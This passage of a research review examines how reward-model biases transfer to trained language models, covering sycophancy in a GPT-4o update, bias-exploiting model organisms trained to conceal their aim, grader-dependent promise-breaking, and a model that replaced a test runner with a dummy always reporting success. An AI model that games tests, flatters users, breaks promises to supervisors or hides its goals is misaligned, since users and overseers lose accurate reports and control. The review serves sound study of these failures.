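The paper summarises the loss of variance as 30% to 40% for PPO and 25% to 30% for DPO, although its table gives 12% to 65% and 20% to 33%. In a human evaluation of 50 pairs, three annotators also found the summaries more neutral after preference training, with the average expressiveness rating falling from 3.4 to 2.1. *Multilingual Sentiment Aware Text Summarization A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Consistency Maintenance* (2026) also reports a shift towards neutrality under both PPO and DPO.

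Krasitskii and colleagues attribute the loss of emotion mainly to the KL penalty, which is hard to reconcile with the formula. The penalty pulls the policy towards the starting model, whose summaries were the most emotional. A stronger penalty should therefore preserve more emotion, but in the table it preserves less. In support, they say that the penalty accounts for 82% of the pressure against emotional words, but this appears to be a misreading. Each component's positive and negative shares add to 1, so the figure seems to mean that 82% of the penalty's own influence was negative.

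A reward model that favours neutral wording is a more plausible cause, and Krasitskii and colleagues acknowledge that it may contribute, but they didn't measure its preference directly. One test would be to have the reward model score pairs of summaries with the same facts, one calling a situation "deeply concerning" and the other describing it flatly. Until someone runs this test, the study is evidence that policies become more neutral after preference training, but not that they learned neutrality from the reward model.

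### Rewards based on moral theories

The experiment with the most explicitly moral rewards didn't produce the intended change. In *Training Ethical Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Duarte-Vasquez, Thapa and colleagues (2026) trained a separate reward model for each of the five parts of the ETHICS dataset. Each reward model learned from pairs of written justifications, from which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the one that better fitted the moral theory. They then used PPO to train a policy for each theory and checked its answers against the dataset's human labels. The table covers four of the theories.

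| Theory | Original model | After supervised fine-tuning | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 52.0% | 62.7% | 52.3% |
| Virtue ethics | 55.5% | 78.6% | 56.4% |
| Utilitarianism | 33.3% | 96.9% | 32.2% |
| Deontology | 51.2% | 48.5% | 51.9% |

The 96.9% figure is probably inflated, because the correct answer in the utilitarianism items could be identified from its position. Even so, the policies trained with PPO ended up within about 1 percentage point of the original model on all four theories. Using a large language model's scores directly instead of training a reward model gave nearly the same results.

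Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues noticed that even good answers received low rewards, between 0 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They suggest that the policies learned to give generic replies because these scored better. Low scores alone wouldn't cause this, because shifting every reward by the same amount leaves the best policy unchanged. Generic replies would have to score higher than good ones, and the paper doesn't show that they did. The results also closely resemble what would happen if PPO had started from the original model and barely changed it, although the paper describes fine-tuning as the preparation for PPO.

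The reward models may not have learned much about ethics either. In the accuracy test, the preferred justification always came from Gemini and the rejected one from Llama 2, so a reward model could pass by recognizing Gemini's writing style. This experiment can't show whether a policy would absorb a moral theory from a reward model that had learned one. Bhatia and colleagues' test with one-sided political data is more informative, and in that test the usual KL penalty prevented most of the change.

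### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case from a commercial product is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that, as well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

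OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of several reward signals. The GPT‑4o update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this signal can favour agreeable replies, and that the update's combined changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

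An invented example shows how a change in weights could do this even if the scores each signal gives stay the same. Suppose the primary signal subtracts 1 point for a sycophantic reply and the thumbs signal adds 1.5. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight, the sycophantic reply loses 0.75 points overall. If the two signals have equal weight, it gains 0.25 points. For a policy that starts out sycophantic in 30% of its replies, the formula with β = 2 gives a rate of 9% under the first weighting and 41% under the second.

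OpenAI's account is good evidence that the mix of rewards changed and that the people with access to the training records considered this change a likely cause. It doesn't establish how much the thumbs signal contributed. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed memory and added more recent data. Neither post gives reward scores for agreeable and less agreeable replies, or results from a version trained without the thumbs signal. It is also unclear whether OpenAI trained a separate reward model on the thumbs data or used them in some other way.

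The account shows why ordinary testing can miss a problem like this. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users before release, and they seemed to like it. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward was based on, so a policy that had learned to please users in the moment would probably do well in them. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It later wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

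A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) provided more direct evidence about a reward signal. It investigates why OpenAI's models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI compared replies to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward designed for this personality favoured the replies with those words.

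The habit also appeared without the Nerdy personality, as the next section discusses. It may have spread through the training data. Developers reuse a model's replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. A later model can therefore pick up a preference without training on the original reward. A KL penalty wouldn't remove the preference, because the starting model would already have it.

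## Policies that exploit reward-model biases they were never trained on

In the cases so far, the policy learned a habit from a reward signal that favored it. Work published by Anthropic describes a policy that exploits supposed reward-model biases it was never rewarded for exploiting. How surprising this is depends on what the policy had been shown, and "never shown" can mean three different things.

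Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to Spanish replies that contain a color word. A policy could discover this from scores alone, through the ordinary transfer described in the previous section. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov give a more dramatic example. They trained two open models, GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, on programming tasks with exploitable tests, and never told the models that exploits existed. Without any demonstration, GPT-OSS found that it could replace the program that ran the test commands with a dummy that always reported success, and training then rewarded it for doing so.

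A policy could also have read about the bias without ever being rewarded for exploiting it. For example, its training text might state that reward models give higher scores to Spanish replies with color words, while its reward training contains no Spanish. If the policy then adds color words to its Spanish replies, it can't have learned to do so directly from the scores. Researchers call this a held-out bias because they exclude it from the reward training and use it only to test generalization.

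Finally, the policy might first learn of the bias from the prompt, for instance if a user pastes in a news article about it. To exploit the bias, the policy would have to combine this new fact with a general tendency to please reward models.

The frequent mentions of goblins by OpenAI's models are a different case, because a rewarded habit spread to new settings without the models exploiting a new bias. The reward for the "Nerdy" personality favored these mentions, but they also appeared outside it. OpenAI's figures imply that a response with that personality contained roughly 80 times as many mentions, on average, as a response without it.

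### Training on fictional research

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a replication of an earlier Anthropic "model organism", a language model that researchers deliberately give a flaw so that they can study it. Marks and colleagues made the original from Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and four teams then tried to find the flaw. The replication starts from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and anyone can download the model and its training data.

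The researchers first trained Llama on synthetic documents describing 52 biases that a fictional Oxford study had found in reward models. According to these documents, reward models prefer, for example, recipes that contain chocolate, numbers written with a decimal place, and country names followed by the population in brackets. This stage, called mid-training, used plain text rather than conversations to imitate additional pretraining.

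For the preference training that came next, the mid-trained model wrote six replies to each of a large set of ordinary prompts. For four of the replies, the researchers told the model that its goal was to maximize a reward model's score, and they wrote the opening of a private plan for exploiting the biases from the Oxford study. They then discarded the plan and kept the reply. The model wrote the other two replies without these instructions, and those replies exploited fewer biases.

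A language model acting as a classifier then counted the biases that each reply had an opportunity to exploit and did exploit, and this count was the reward. A recipe for onion soup that included chocolate and called for 4.0 onions would get 2 points. The researchers paired the two highest-scoring replies to each prompt with the two lowest-scoring ones and trained the model on the pairs with DPO.

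The researchers held out five biases from this stage, leaving 46 that could earn reward. The remaining bias concerns replies that admit to flaws in RLHF, and they used it separately. They removed every training example in which the classifier found that one of the five held-out biases had been, or could have been, exploited. A last round of training taught the model to conceal its aim when questioned, and it kept exploiting the biases afterwards.

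For the test, Claude wrote 100 prompts for each of the five held-out biases and for five of the trained ones. The prompts were meant to make the biased behavior look obviously out of place, as chocolate would in a Caesar salad dressing. A language model judged whether each reply exploited the bias. DPO raised the rate of exploitation for both the trained and the held-out biases.

With 100 replies per bias, a measured rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. A bigger limitation is that five invented held-out biases are too few to show how widely the effect would extend to others.

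### Why supervised fine-tuning had the opposite effect

Sheshadri and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring replies alone. The model then exploited the trained biases more, though the increase was smaller than under DPO. It exploited the held-out biases less than it had after mid-training on the documents alone.

The researchers suspect a flaw in their data filter, which used a classifier to judge whether a reply exploited a held-out bias and whether it could have. If the classifier was worse at the second judgment, some replies that passed up an opportunity would have stayed in the data. Suppose the filter missed a Spanish conversation about train times. The high-scoring reply says "3.0 trenes", the low-scoring one says "3 trenes", and neither takes the opportunity to include a color word. Supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring reply would teach the model to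 use needless decimals and to write Spanish without color words.

DPO learns from the difference between the two replies, so whatever they share largely cancels out. If the decimal contributes d to a reply's score and the absence of color words contributes s, then

$$\text{score}(\text{chosen}) - \text{score}(\text{rejected}) = (d + s) - s = d$$

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that DPO therefore teaches a general rule, to exploit whatever bias applies, which the model extends to the held-out biases.

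The first half of this explanation is plausible. The instructions for judging whether a bias could have been exploited tell the classifier both to "be inclusive" and to "be conservative", so mistakes seem likely.

But the DPO result could also be explained without any general rule, if the filter missed some examples of the held-out biases. Most of the high-scoring replies probably came from the model when it had been told to exploit the Oxford study's biases, which include the held-out ones. In a hypothetical case, training on the documents alone makes the model use color words in 20% of its Spanish replies, and color words get past the filter in 5% of the chosen Spanish replies and 1% of the rejected ones. Supervised fine-tuning would then pull the model's rate down towards 5%, while DPO would push it up because color words are five times as common in the chosen replies. This would match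 both findings. The training data are public, so someone could settle the matter by counting how often the chosen and rejected replies exploit the held-out biases.

### Pleasing reward models or repeating the documents

Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the model has internalized the aim of pleasing reward models. But even if the filter worked perfectly, there may be a simpler explanation. The documents describe 52 odd habits, and rewarding 46 of them might make everything in the documents more likely, whether or not the model connects the habits with reward models.

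An experiment could separate the two explanations by having the documents attribute half of the habits to reward models and half to another group, such as magazine editors. If DPO on some of the reward-model habits made the model show the other reward-model habits more often, but not the editors' habits, the model would have to be responding to which group the documents said liked each habit.

In a related test, the researchers put several news articles in the model's prompt, one of which revealed a new reward-model preference, such as for bullet points or a certain word. They then asked about a different article and checked whether the answer had the preferred feature. In the control version, the article attributed the same kind of preference to someone else, such as a mathematician or an academic reviewer. If a model used bullet points in 30% of its answers when a mathematician liked them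 and in 32% when reward models did, the difference would be 2 percentage points.

This difference grew by 11 points during training for the original Haiku-based model but only slightly for Llama, where the confidence intervals largely overlapped. The Haiku result is better evidence of an aim than anything in the held-out test, because the documents had never mentioned the new preferences. The Llama result gives little reason to think that the model learned more than a collection of habits. It is unclear why the results differ, because the two experiments used different base models and training methods (reinforcement learning in the original, only DPO in the replication).

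But a weak result on a test like this doesn't rule out reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) argues that stating a grader's preference in the prompt is an unreliable way to detect it. A model may not believe the claim, or may recognize it as a test and do what it thinks the evaluator wants. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5.5 noticed that users and the grader supposedly wanted different code, treated this as a test, and wrote what the users wanted. Hiding the preference in a news article makes the test less obvious but doesn't remove the problem.

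Sheshadri and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to split Llama's internal activity into features. They ranked the features by their activity at the marker that opens the assistant's turn and examined the top 20. One of these, feature 30277, was active at the words where the model exploited several unrelated biases: needless decimals, populations in brackets, film recommendations, encouragement to vote, and contrasts laid out as lists. It was also active when the model read the fictional documents, including mentions of the Oxford study.

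This suggests that the model had linked the habits to each other and to the documents, which fits both explanations. The feature's earlier meaning doesn't help much, because in the original Llama it responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry and machine learning. Suppressing the feature to see whether the model stopped exploiting the held-out biases would be more informative, but the researchers don't report doing this.

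### Voting, doctors and climate change

Most of the 52 biases concern programming style, formatting or trivia, but a few have some connection to values. One favors replies that urge people to vote. Others penalize replies that mention climate change or that tell people with a health problem to see a doctor.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared the released model with the original Llama to recover what the released model had been trained on. Its list of held-out biases includes color words in Spanish, compliments in Chinese and omitting climate change. It is less clear whether the voting bias was held out, so the model's reminders to vote aren't reliable evidence that a policy can pick up a political habit without being rewarded for it.

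The voting habit shows how strange these behaviors can look. Anthropic has published a transcript in which an AI auditor investigates a model trained on the same fictional studies and reports that it inserted reminders to vote into conversations about sewing and philosophy. The report isn't a reliable measurement, since it lists 139 behaviors and attributes all of them to the training documents.

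Climate change is therefore the most relevant of the known held-out items, but it is also one of the hardest to measure. A color word is easy to find in a reply, but a reply may leave out climate change for ordinary reasons. To address this, the researchers asked for test questions where the omission would be clearly unhelpful, presumably ones like why a glacier is shrinking. The finding also concerns the held-out biases as a group, so it doesn't by itself establish that the model became more likely to avoid climate change.

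Even a clear rise would show only that the model had learned to avoid a subject, not that its opinions on climate policy had changed. A reminder to vote doesn't favor any party. None of these items involves taking a side on a question like the one about the dying father.

A closer test would add an ethical bias to the training documents, such as a claim that reward models prefer advice that puts honesty before comfort. The preference training could leave out every conversation where the two conflict. If the model then became more likely to recommend honesty in such conversations, it would have changed its moral advice to suit a preference that was only described in its training documents. A second copy of the model should be trained on documents saying that reward models prefer comfort, because documents about honesty might make any model give honesty more weight, whichever preference they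 describe.

### What the experiment supplied in advance

The held-out biases were absent from the reward training, but the model had been trained on text about each of them. The fall under supervised fine-tuning shows that it already exploited them to some extent before any preference training. Ordinary policies may have a weaker form of this knowledge, because many published papers describe reward models' bias toward length and agreement, and some of these papers are probably in newer models' training data.

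The experiment also used a count of exploited biases as the reward instead of a trained reward model, so the simplest way to get a high score was to exploit every listed bias that fitted the conversation. A real reward model gives most of its points for other things, such as following the user's request, and its biases are usually weaker and less consistent. Training on such scores would do much less to reinforce a general rule of exploiting biases. The experiment also can't show that the held-out habits earned the policy a higher score, since no actual reward model scored its replies.

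The documents also supplied the idea of pleasing a reward model, since they presented the habits as things that reward models like. The instructions used to generate the replies made high scores the explicit goal. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a model has this idea and is then rewarded for acting on it, but it gives no evidence that a model would come up with the idea during ordinary training.

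### Honesty that depends on the grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, reversed the order. They took checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, then trained them on synthetic documents about what the grader rewards. If the checkpoints then followed the grader's preferences, it was probably not because they had been rewarded for exploiting biases described in documents.

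They made two copies of each checkpoint. One copy read that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other read the reverse. Their summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), explains why a single copy wouldn't be enough. A model that reads that the grader likes something may do more of it because the documents brought it to mind, or because it infers that users like it too. Setting the grader against another authority makes these explanations less likely. The researchers measure the result as a gap:

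$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{other wants not-}f) - \text{rate}(\text{grader wants not-}f,\ \text{other wants } f)$$

Here f is some behavior, and each rate is how often a copy shows it.

In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then finds it needs the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

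| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards task completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The copy of the late checkpoint that believed the grader rewarded honesty kept its promise 91% of the time, even though it had also read that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task completed. The 87% rate of broken promises should be interpreted more cautiously, because the late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before it read any documents. Telling it that the grader rewards task completion didn't make it less honest.

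The gap also grew during training across 14 coding evaluations, with checkpoints increasingly following the grader's supposed preferences on neutral matters, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. The gap changed much less when the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, such as users and a fictional European law. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular.

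This is stronger evidence than the Llama replication that training on rewards can produce a general tendency to follow a grader's preferences. Honesty is also closer to a moral value than chocolate in recipes is. But the documents still described the grader's preferences, the tasks were mostly technical, and the checkpoints had not gone through the safety training given to released models. Højmark and colleagues tested trained policies and did not measure any reward model's preferences, so the study doesn't show whether a policy would infer a reward model's moral leanings from its scores.

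### Does reward exploitation spread to wider values?

Some researchers worry that a model that learns to exploit its rewards will become worse in other ways, but the evidence is mixed. Yudelson and Ivanov describe an Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks in training also began to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, an open reproduction by the UK's AI Security Institute, found consistent cheating but only occasional wider misconduct, which Yudelson and Ivanov put at roughly 4% to 12% in the best cases. Yudelson and Ivanov's own two models cheated often but scored close to zero on the same kinds of misconduct, apart from one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. They think the models learned programming tricks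 rather than a new character, but concede that the training may have been too short or too narrow. Højmark and colleagues found that training GPT-OSS 120b to cheat raised its average grader gap on a question of coding style from 33 to 86 points, so a model may become much more responsive to graders without becoming malicious in general.

Anthropic and the AI Security Institute first trained their models on documents describing the exploits, whereas Yudelson and Ivanov let their models find the exploits alone. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that such documents may lead a model to treat reward exploitation as a single trait, perhaps one that belongs to a malicious character. This idea needs a direct test that gives the same model the same reward training with and without the documents. If it is right, it would also apply to the Llama replication, whose documents presented 52 unrelated habits as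 examples of one thing. The wider misconduct in these studies was mostly sabotage and deception, so it is still unclear whether exploiting rewards changes a model's views on contested moral questions.

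## What happens when a bias is corrected

Developers who find a bias in a reward model can retrain it on new preference pairs, remove part of its internal representation, or change how it computes each score. Each approach can reduce the bias it targets, but the effect on the policy is harder to predict. For example, a policy that is no longer rewarded for long replies may raise its score some other way. Nearly all published corrections target style rather than values.

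### Training on counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues added training data to try to correct the five biases they had measured. They searched the Skywork preference pairs, on which their four reward models had trained, for pairs in which neither reply showed a given bias. GPT-4o then rewrote the rejected reply to add that bias. For example, to correct a preference for vagueness, they took a pair of specific answers and had GPT-4o make the rejected one vague. They then fine-tuned the reward models on a mix of these new pairs and ordinary ones from a chatbot comparison website.

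On average across the five features, the reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% of pairs to 32.5%, but the change varied widely between features.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Agreement with the user | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

The last two results look like overcorrection. Before the extra training, the reward models already chose lists about as often as people did, and chose flattering replies less often. The method makes overcorrection likely because the added feature always appears in the rejected reply. Such pairs train a reward model to penalize lists even after it has stopped favoring them. Adding lists to some of the chosen replies might fix this. The three smaller changes could also be noise, since people judged only 100 pairs per feature.

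Average RewardBench scores stayed about the same. Bharadwaj et al. did not train a policy. He et al. also retrained reward models, but used biases found by RewardExplainer instead of a fixed list.

On a moral question, someone has to decide which reply should be rejected. Adding a reproach to the rejected reply would teach a reward model to penalize moralizing, which many people would welcome, but the same method would teach it to penalize honesty if the added text were advice to tell the truth.

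### Removing a direction from the representation

Fein and colleagues correct a reward model without retraining it. Before a reward model outputs a score, it represents the prompt and reply as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. To find the part that tracks length, they averaged the hidden states of long correct maths solutions, subtracted the average for short correct solutions to the same problems, and scaled the difference to length 1. The result is a direction, p. They then remove that direction from the hidden state h of every reply:

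$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

The term pᵀh measures how far the hidden state h extends along p, and α sets how much of that component to remove. Setting α = 1 removes all of it.

To illustrate the effect, suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, the reward is the first number, and the length direction is p = (0.6, 0.8).

| Reply | Hidden state | Reward | pᵀh | New hidden state | New reward |
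|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | (3.0, −1.0) | 3.0 | 1 | (2.4, −1.8) | 2.4 |
| Long and wrong | (3.8, 3.4) | 3.8 | 5 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 |

Most of the long reply's score came from the length direction, so projecting that direction out gives the short, correct reply the higher score. If correctness had also been partly aligned with the length direction, the projection would have removed some of the score for correctness too.

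The method worked for length in both directions. In DeBERTa, which favored long replies, the correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. In Skywork-Llama-8B, which had penalized padded solutions, it rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. The method also worked for expressions of doubt. After the correction, every reward model favored the direct answer on questions it had ranked correctly and the one that expressed doubt on questions it had got wrong. The preference for answers in a particular position in a list weakened in three of the five models.

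Removing a bias direction too strongly can destroy useful information. In the test with confidence labels, fully removing the confidence directions lowered the correlation between Skywork-Llama-8B's preferred label and its accuracy from 0.35 to 0.13, while half-strength removal left it unchanged. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, full removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. The right strength therefore depends on the reward model, and a developer needs labelled data to find it.

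Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 went from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction and didn't change after the uncertainty correction. Fein and colleagues call this non-inferior, but their test only rules out a loss of 5 points or more, about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. Their best-of-n results are more reassuring, since average accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%, when the corrected reward models chose among 64 solutions to each maths problem.

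### Adjusting the reward model at scoring time

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, changed the activity of individual neurons while the reward model scored a reply. They studied five features: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold type. They found the neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with each feature across 500 benchmark items. During scoring, they held those neurons at their median values, whatever the reply, to estimate how two replies would compare if they were equal in these respects. The intervention affected 1.7% of the neurons in one reward model, GRM, and less than 0.1% in another, FsfairX.

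They compared it with a method from Huang and colleagues, which uses regression to estimate the effect of length on reward and then subtracts that effect. The table shows the results for FsfairX on RM-Bench. The correct reply has the more attractive style in the easy part of that benchmark, and the wrong reply has it in the hard part.

| Version of FsfairX | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
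| Original | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length regression | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Neuron intervention | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

The regression reversed the reward model's style preference, while the neuron intervention barely changed it. The overall score is almost the same with either method as with no correction. On GRM, the neuron intervention had a slightly larger effect, raising the hard score from 45.7% to 47.6%.

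Shinoda and colleagues also used the reward models to label preference pairs and trained Llama and Gemma policies on them with DPO. With the neuron intervention, length-adjusted win rates rose by 0.4 to 4.4 points across all four combinations of policy and reward model. Weaker biases may not explain these gains, because both policies trained on FsfairX's labels improved even though it rated the longer reply higher in 63.2% of pairs before the intervention and 63.4% after.

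Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit only the reward model's last step, which multiplies the hidden state by a list of weights w to get the score. For an attribute with direction C, the new weights are

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C}{C^\top C}\,C$$

Removing a direction from these weights gives the same scores as removing it from every hidden state, so this correction is algebraically the same as the one Fein and colleagues use, with λ in place of α. The methods differ in how they find the direction and decide what to correct. Liu and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder so that some of its features track named attributes, including length, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. For each new dataset, BiasReducer picks the attributes that most affect the scores, which requires no data on which replies people preferred.

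The version that combines several edits raised average accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench from 52.5% to 60.8%, and on two other bias tests by 18.0 and 6.9 points. The RM-Bench gain is hard to interpret without results on the easy part, because the length regression added 30 points to FsfairX's accuracy on the hard part by overcorrecting.

Liu and colleagues then trained two policies, one with the original RM-Mistral-7B as the reward model and one with the edited version. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several replies to the same prompt. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the policies' replies.

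| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 |

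The original reward model made both policies wordier and more sycophantic, and the edits prevented most or all of this without lowering the quality ratings. This is good evidence that correcting a reward model can change what a policy learns.

### Sycophancy and moral leanings

Fein and colleagues had less success with sycophancy. They took factual questions that a reward model could answer and added a suggested answer to the user's message. When the suggestion was wrong, the five reward models sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. The researchers couldn't find a linear correction that reduced this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other harm. Agreement with the user and correctness seem to share a direction in these models, so a correction that removes agreement also removes some of the signal for correctness.

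BiasReducer's results don't necessarily conflict with this. Liu and colleagues measured how sycophantic the policies' replies seemed to a judge, not how often the policies agreed with users who were right. A policy that agreed less with all users, whether they were right or wrong, could also get a lower sycophancy rating. Running the test from Fein and colleagues on the edited reward model would show whether it still favors correct answers when the user suggests them.

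Fein and colleagues also class the preference for a particular language model's style as resistant to linear correction. They argue that style is hard to separate from content and that the preference can have several sources, which vary with the prompt.

None of these corrections targeted a moral or political leaning. Fein and colleagues expect fairness to be as hard to correct as sycophancy, and there is reason to expect the same of moral values generally. Unlike length, which a good reward model should usually ignore, honesty should affect its scores. If a developer thought a reward model put too much weight on honesty when people ask about dying relatives, they could find an honesty direction by comparing honest replies with comforting ones, then remove it. But the reward model might then also stop penalizing a reply that helps someone deceive investors. A weaker correction would still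 reduce the weight on honesty in both cases, although the developer wanted to change only the first.

Retraining can be more selective, because the new pairs can cover only the situations where the bias is unwelcome. But it may take a lot of data, judging by Christian and colleagues' (2026) estimate of roughly 100,000 pairs for one difference between two base models.

### How correcting one bias can strengthen another

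Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that training still pushes a policy to score well after a feature is removed from the reward. The features that reward models wrongly favor tend to be correlated with quality and with each other. When a developer penalizes one, training can push the policy towards another.

A hypothetical example shows how this could happen with moral advice. The daughter of the dying father says she is inclined to tell him he is forgiven. Before reward training, 40% of the policy's replies are short and 60% are long. Half of the short replies endorse her inclination, but only a quarter of the long ones do, because a long reply has room for objections. The reward model gives 1 point for a long reply and 1 point for an endorsement. The table shows the results of the formula for training with a KL penalty, at β = 1, when the developer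 changes only the points for length.

| Points for a long reply | Share of long replies | Share of endorsements |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (original) | 76% | 54% |
| 0 (length bias removed) | 54% | 59% |
| −1 (penalty too large) | 30% | 65% |

An endorsement earns 1 point in every row, but endorsements become more common because the correction favors short replies, which endorse the user more often. The developer wanted shorter replies, but the resulting policy also more often tells the user what she wants to hear.

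Lamparth and colleagues found a similar association in real replies to moral questions. They analysed 14,375 replies by eight language models to posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged every poster to be at fault. Replies that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after controlling for the model and the post. When the researchers asked the models for a simple verdict, they found no reliable association between the verdict and length. The association in the full replies is a correlation in the output of trained policies, so it shows that the conditions for substitution exist but doesn't establish that a length penalty would cause it.

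### Why fixed test data can't identify the outcome

A developer who tested the corrected reward model on a fixed set of pairs would find the preference for length gone and the preference for endorsement unchanged. The correction would look like a complete success, because fixed pairs can't measure how often a policy will write each kind of reply.

Lamparth and colleagues distinguish several outcomes of a correction by how the trained policy changes. In a successful correction, the policy's replies improve and no other unwanted feature changes. In a contaminated success, the replies improve overall but another unwanted feature changes. In substitution, another unwanted feature changes and the replies don't improve. In overcorrection, the replies get worse although no other unwanted feature changes.

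There is a proof that no score computed only on fixed data can reliably distinguish these four outcomes. It keeps the reward model, the correction and the test data the same and changes only the policy's starting point. Every benchmark score is then identical, but four different starting policies lead to the four outcomes. This holds even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every reply.

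Suppose that, in the daughter's example, the starting policy's short and long replies had endorsed her equally often, with the same overall share of endorsements. That share would then have been 59% both before and after the points for length were removed. If the long replies had endorsed her more often than the short ones, removing the points would have lowered the share. The reward model and its test scores would be the same in both cases as in the original example.

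The theorem shows that benchmarks mislead for at least one set of starting policies, so a good benchmark score can't by itself establish that a correction worked. The theorem doesn't establish how often benchmarks mislead in practice.

### The length-penalty experiment

Lamparth and colleagues then looked for substitution in an actual training run. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against Skywork-Llama-8B, subtracting a penalty for length from each score:

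$$\text{score} = r(x,y) - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

The experiment used three settings, λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four policies trained at each. At λ = 8, a 200-token reply loses 16 points.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average reply length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
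| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The third row is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer is stated more confidently than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. The penalty shortened the replies as intended, but the policy also became more confident and less accurate. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the damage. The policy's tendency to give in to users did not change significantly.

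The runs without a length penalty kept the starting model's confidence and trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the drop in accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure moved from length to confidence, because cutting words discourages hedging and reward models favor confident answers. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. A model trained to be brief might drop its hedges to save words, even if the reward model didn't favor confidence. It might also lose accuracy because it has less room to work out an answer. Repeating the experiment without the reward model's preference for confidence would help test the explanation. If that preference is the cause, confidence should rise less.

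The penalty may also have been larger than the bias. Skywork-Llama-8B already gave lower scores to padded maths solutions in the earlier tests, so the experiment may show what happens when a developer overcorrects by a wide margin. Developers could easily do that by accident, though.

Shinoda and colleagues' results may contain a small second case. When they used a length penalty with GRM to label preference pairs, the trained Gemma policy wrote replies about 22% shorter but used more exclamation marks, 0.66 per reply instead of 0.50. This happened even though the penalty had reduced the share of pairs won by the reply with more exclamation marks from 68% to 59%. The increase did not appear with FsfairX, and a difference this small could be due to chance.

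### Testing a correction on the policy's own replies

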